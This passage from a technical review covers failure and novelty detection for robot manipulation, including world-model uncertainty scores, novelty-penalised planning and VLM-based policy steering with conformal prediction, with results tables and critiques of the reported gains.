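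Training *SAFE* also requires failed runs, and its developers labelled every moment of those runs as failing. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this mislabels many normal movements. For example, a robot putting a carrot in a bowl may grasp the carrot correctly and fail only when placing it.

Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, uses the same whole-run labels differently. Training pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in successful runs. It also finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score, treats that as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. Hide-and-Seek improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the strongest earlier detector of the same type, and its alarms came close to the point where human annotators marked the start of the failure.

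That is early enough for a carrot, since the robot can stop and try again. With a hot pan or an open bottle of drain cleaner, the start of the failure may already be the accident. Having a VLM watch the robot is no quicker. Park and colleagues note that VLM monitors tend to notice a failure only once it has fully developed, and their own method ran more than 2,000 times faster than the VLM monitor they tested. Collecting failed runs is also a problem, because an engineer has to break glasses to get examples of broken ones.

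### Predicting the next observation

World models may give earlier warnings because they predict what will follow an action, but not every detector that uses one warns early. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a robot that predicts its next few states, acts, and then compares the predictions with what happened. The robot treats a large error as a sign of unfamiliar conditions, but the error appears only after the action. The method also assumes that the policy is uncertain wherever the world model is wrong, on the grounds that both learned from the same data. That assumption may not hold when a robot drops a tea towel into a basket, because the towel's folds are unpredictable but don't matter to the task.

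Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, use the world model's own uncertainty, which is available before the next observation. Their model compresses camera images with a pretrained network from NVIDIA, combines them with the robot's recent positions and commands, and predicts a range of values for each number in the next latent state. The score is the average width of those ranges,

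*U* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ σᵢ

where σᵢ is the predicted standard deviation of number *i*, and *n* is how many numbers there are. The team trained the world model only on normal runs, so its predictions should be less certain when events depart from them.

In a simulated task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a slot. *U* was generally higher than in normal runs both when the researchers recoloured the block and when they reduced or removed its friction. Friction isn't visible in a still image, but the model could detect its effects from the block's movements. A robot that used this signal would get no warning that an object was slippery until it had started pushing.

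The second test used recordings of a technician remotely operating a two-armed robot to plug in cables in a data centre. The world model learned from 83 normal runs, and the main failure was a dropped cable. An alarm based on *U* classified 92.0% of test runs correctly, compared with 89.3% for logpZO. The test set had only 7 normal runs and 9 failures, so this difference amounts to less than one run.

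More usefully, *U* rose sharply before the robot dropped a cable, while the grippers still held it. It also rose during three grabs that the operator abandoned although nothing had failed, probably because grabs made up little of the training data. Ward and colleagues warn that a harmless change, such as a new background colour, may also cause a false alarm.

*U* rose even though the image network was pretrained, because the reference set was the robot's normal runs. However, the cable tests didn't include a new object for the robot to handle. A new type of cable would have been closer to the wine glass example, since the image network could have represented it well while the world model had no data on how it bends.

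A robot can also use novelty to choose a different action instead of raising an alarm. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained a second network to reconstruct latent states from the same images that the world model had learned from. It reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so its error serves as a novelty score. The planner then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost:

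cost = (distance from the goal) + *w* · (sum of novelty scores along the way)

In simulations of a robot arm moving granules, rope and cloth, adding the novelty score brought the final arrangement closer to the goal for all three materials. The error for cloth fell from 9.2 to 5.4. These results come from five scenes per material and use the best value of *w* for each. With granules, the lowest non-zero *w* gave a worse result than using no novelty score.

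Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states. A kitchen robot might therefore steer around the wine glass, which is safe but leaves the counter uncleared. With a large *w*, the robot might never practice handling glasses.

Two newer systems detect failures by predicting the results of planned actions. *Foresight* (2026) feeds a world model's predictions into a failure detector that learns from labels on whole runs and needs no access to the policy's internal features. Its limit on false alarms holds only if conditions during use match those in the runs used to set the threshold. *MAIA* (2026) notes that predictive monitors seldom model how contact will unfold under future actions, so it adds force and torque readings.

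### Acting, asking or retraining

Most of the signals above only produce a number, and the designer must decide how the robot responds to it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, presents *uncertainty-aware policy steering*, a system that also chooses the response. Like KnowNo, it offers a VLM several options, but each option describes an outcome the robot's own policy would produce.

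The process runs as follows:

1. The policy proposes ten possible movements for the next part of the task.
2. A world model predicts the images that would follow each one. The policy and the world model take turns, so that each short movement starts from the predicted result of the one before.
3. A VLM describes each predicted outcome in words, and the system merges descriptions that mean the same thing.
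4. The system adds the option "none of the above", and a VLM gives every option a probability.
5. Conformal prediction supplies a cut-off, and the options above it determine the response.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to insert a block into a hole. Its policy can reach only the two back holes. The columns show the probabilities for three different requests:

| Predicted outcome | Back left hole | "My dominant-hand side hole" | Front left hole |
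|---|---|---|---|
| The robot fails to insert the block | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| The block goes into the back left hole | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| The block goes into the back right hole | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| Response | Act | Ask which hole | Ask for a demonstration and retrain |

With a cut-off of, say, 0.30, one outcome remains for the first request, so the robot acts. Two remain for the ambiguous request, so it asks a question. For the front left hole, only "none of the above" remains, which means nothing the policy proposed would work. A person then corrects the robot's movement with a hand controller, and the researchers train a small extra network to add such corrections to the policy's actions.

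Unlike KnowNo, this system takes the arm's abilities into account. If the world model predicts a broken glass for all ten proposed movements, a VLM has a basis for rejecting them all. The VLM's familiarity with wine glasses helps here, because it has to recognise that the pieces on the counter are a bad outcome.

Uncalibrated VLMs were poor at rejecting all the proposed movements, and could still pick one when the policy was incapable of the task and every proposal was faulty. In one example, the user asked for the block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, but all the proposed movements put it in the right-hand hole. When queried directly, the VLM strongly favoured the right-hand hole and did not account for the possibility that the user was left-handed.

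Conformal prediction can compensate for such overconfidence, but only by keeping so many options that the robot asks too often. Yuan and colleagues therefore first have the VLM list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is:

*p*(option) = Σ *p*(option | meaning) · *p*(meaning | request)

The sum covers the possible meanings. If the VLM assigns a 10% chance to the user being left-handed, about 10% of the probability moves to "none of the above", because no proposed movement reaches the left-hand hole. To set the cut-off, the team labelled 80 starting scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous. They scored each example by its *least* likely acceptable option, which encourages the robot to ask about all plausible meanings instead of guessing one.

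On a real arm, the team tested the system by having it place a cup in one of two bins and insert a table leg into one of two holes. There were 20 trials for each type of instruction:

| Method | Cup, clear request | Cup, ambiguous request | Table leg, clear request | Table leg, ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Uncalibrated VLM chooses the movement | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
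| Calibrated VLM, robot may ask questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| The same, after retraining | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

Choosing among the policy's own proposals accounts for most of the gain on clear requests. On ambiguous requests, calibration and questions added 15 percentage points, and retraining added another 15. Each of these two gains amounts to three trials out of 20.

The team also measured the share of steps in a run that required physical help. For the cup, their system needed help on 6% of steps, compared with 16% for EnsembleDAgger, an older method that calls a person when copies of a policy disagree. For the table leg, the figures were 5% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to movements that vary but still achieve the task. EnsembleDAgger doesn't compare velocities as Römer and colleagues do, so this result doesn't show that the signal Römer and colleagues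 use would also trigger too many requests for help.

In these trials, the robot could not do a task because of where the cup or table leg had to go, not because the object was new to it. The robot had practised with both in 100 demonstrations per task, and the world model had learned from those and 250 further runs. The world model would have no such data for the robot's first wine glass. If it had seen only cups, it might predict that the glass rises smoothly in the gripper. The VLM would then read "the robot places the glass in the cupboard" and approve it with high confidence. The failure to detect an unfamiliar object would have moved from the planner to the world model. A hot pan could cause the same mistake, since the predicted images would show it arriving safely in the rack.

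Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes correct predictions and correct descriptions, and they suggest adding the world model's uncertainty in later work. A score like the one Ward and colleagues use could measure that uncertainty. If it were high for all ten predictions, the robot could ask for help before passing any descriptions to the VLM.
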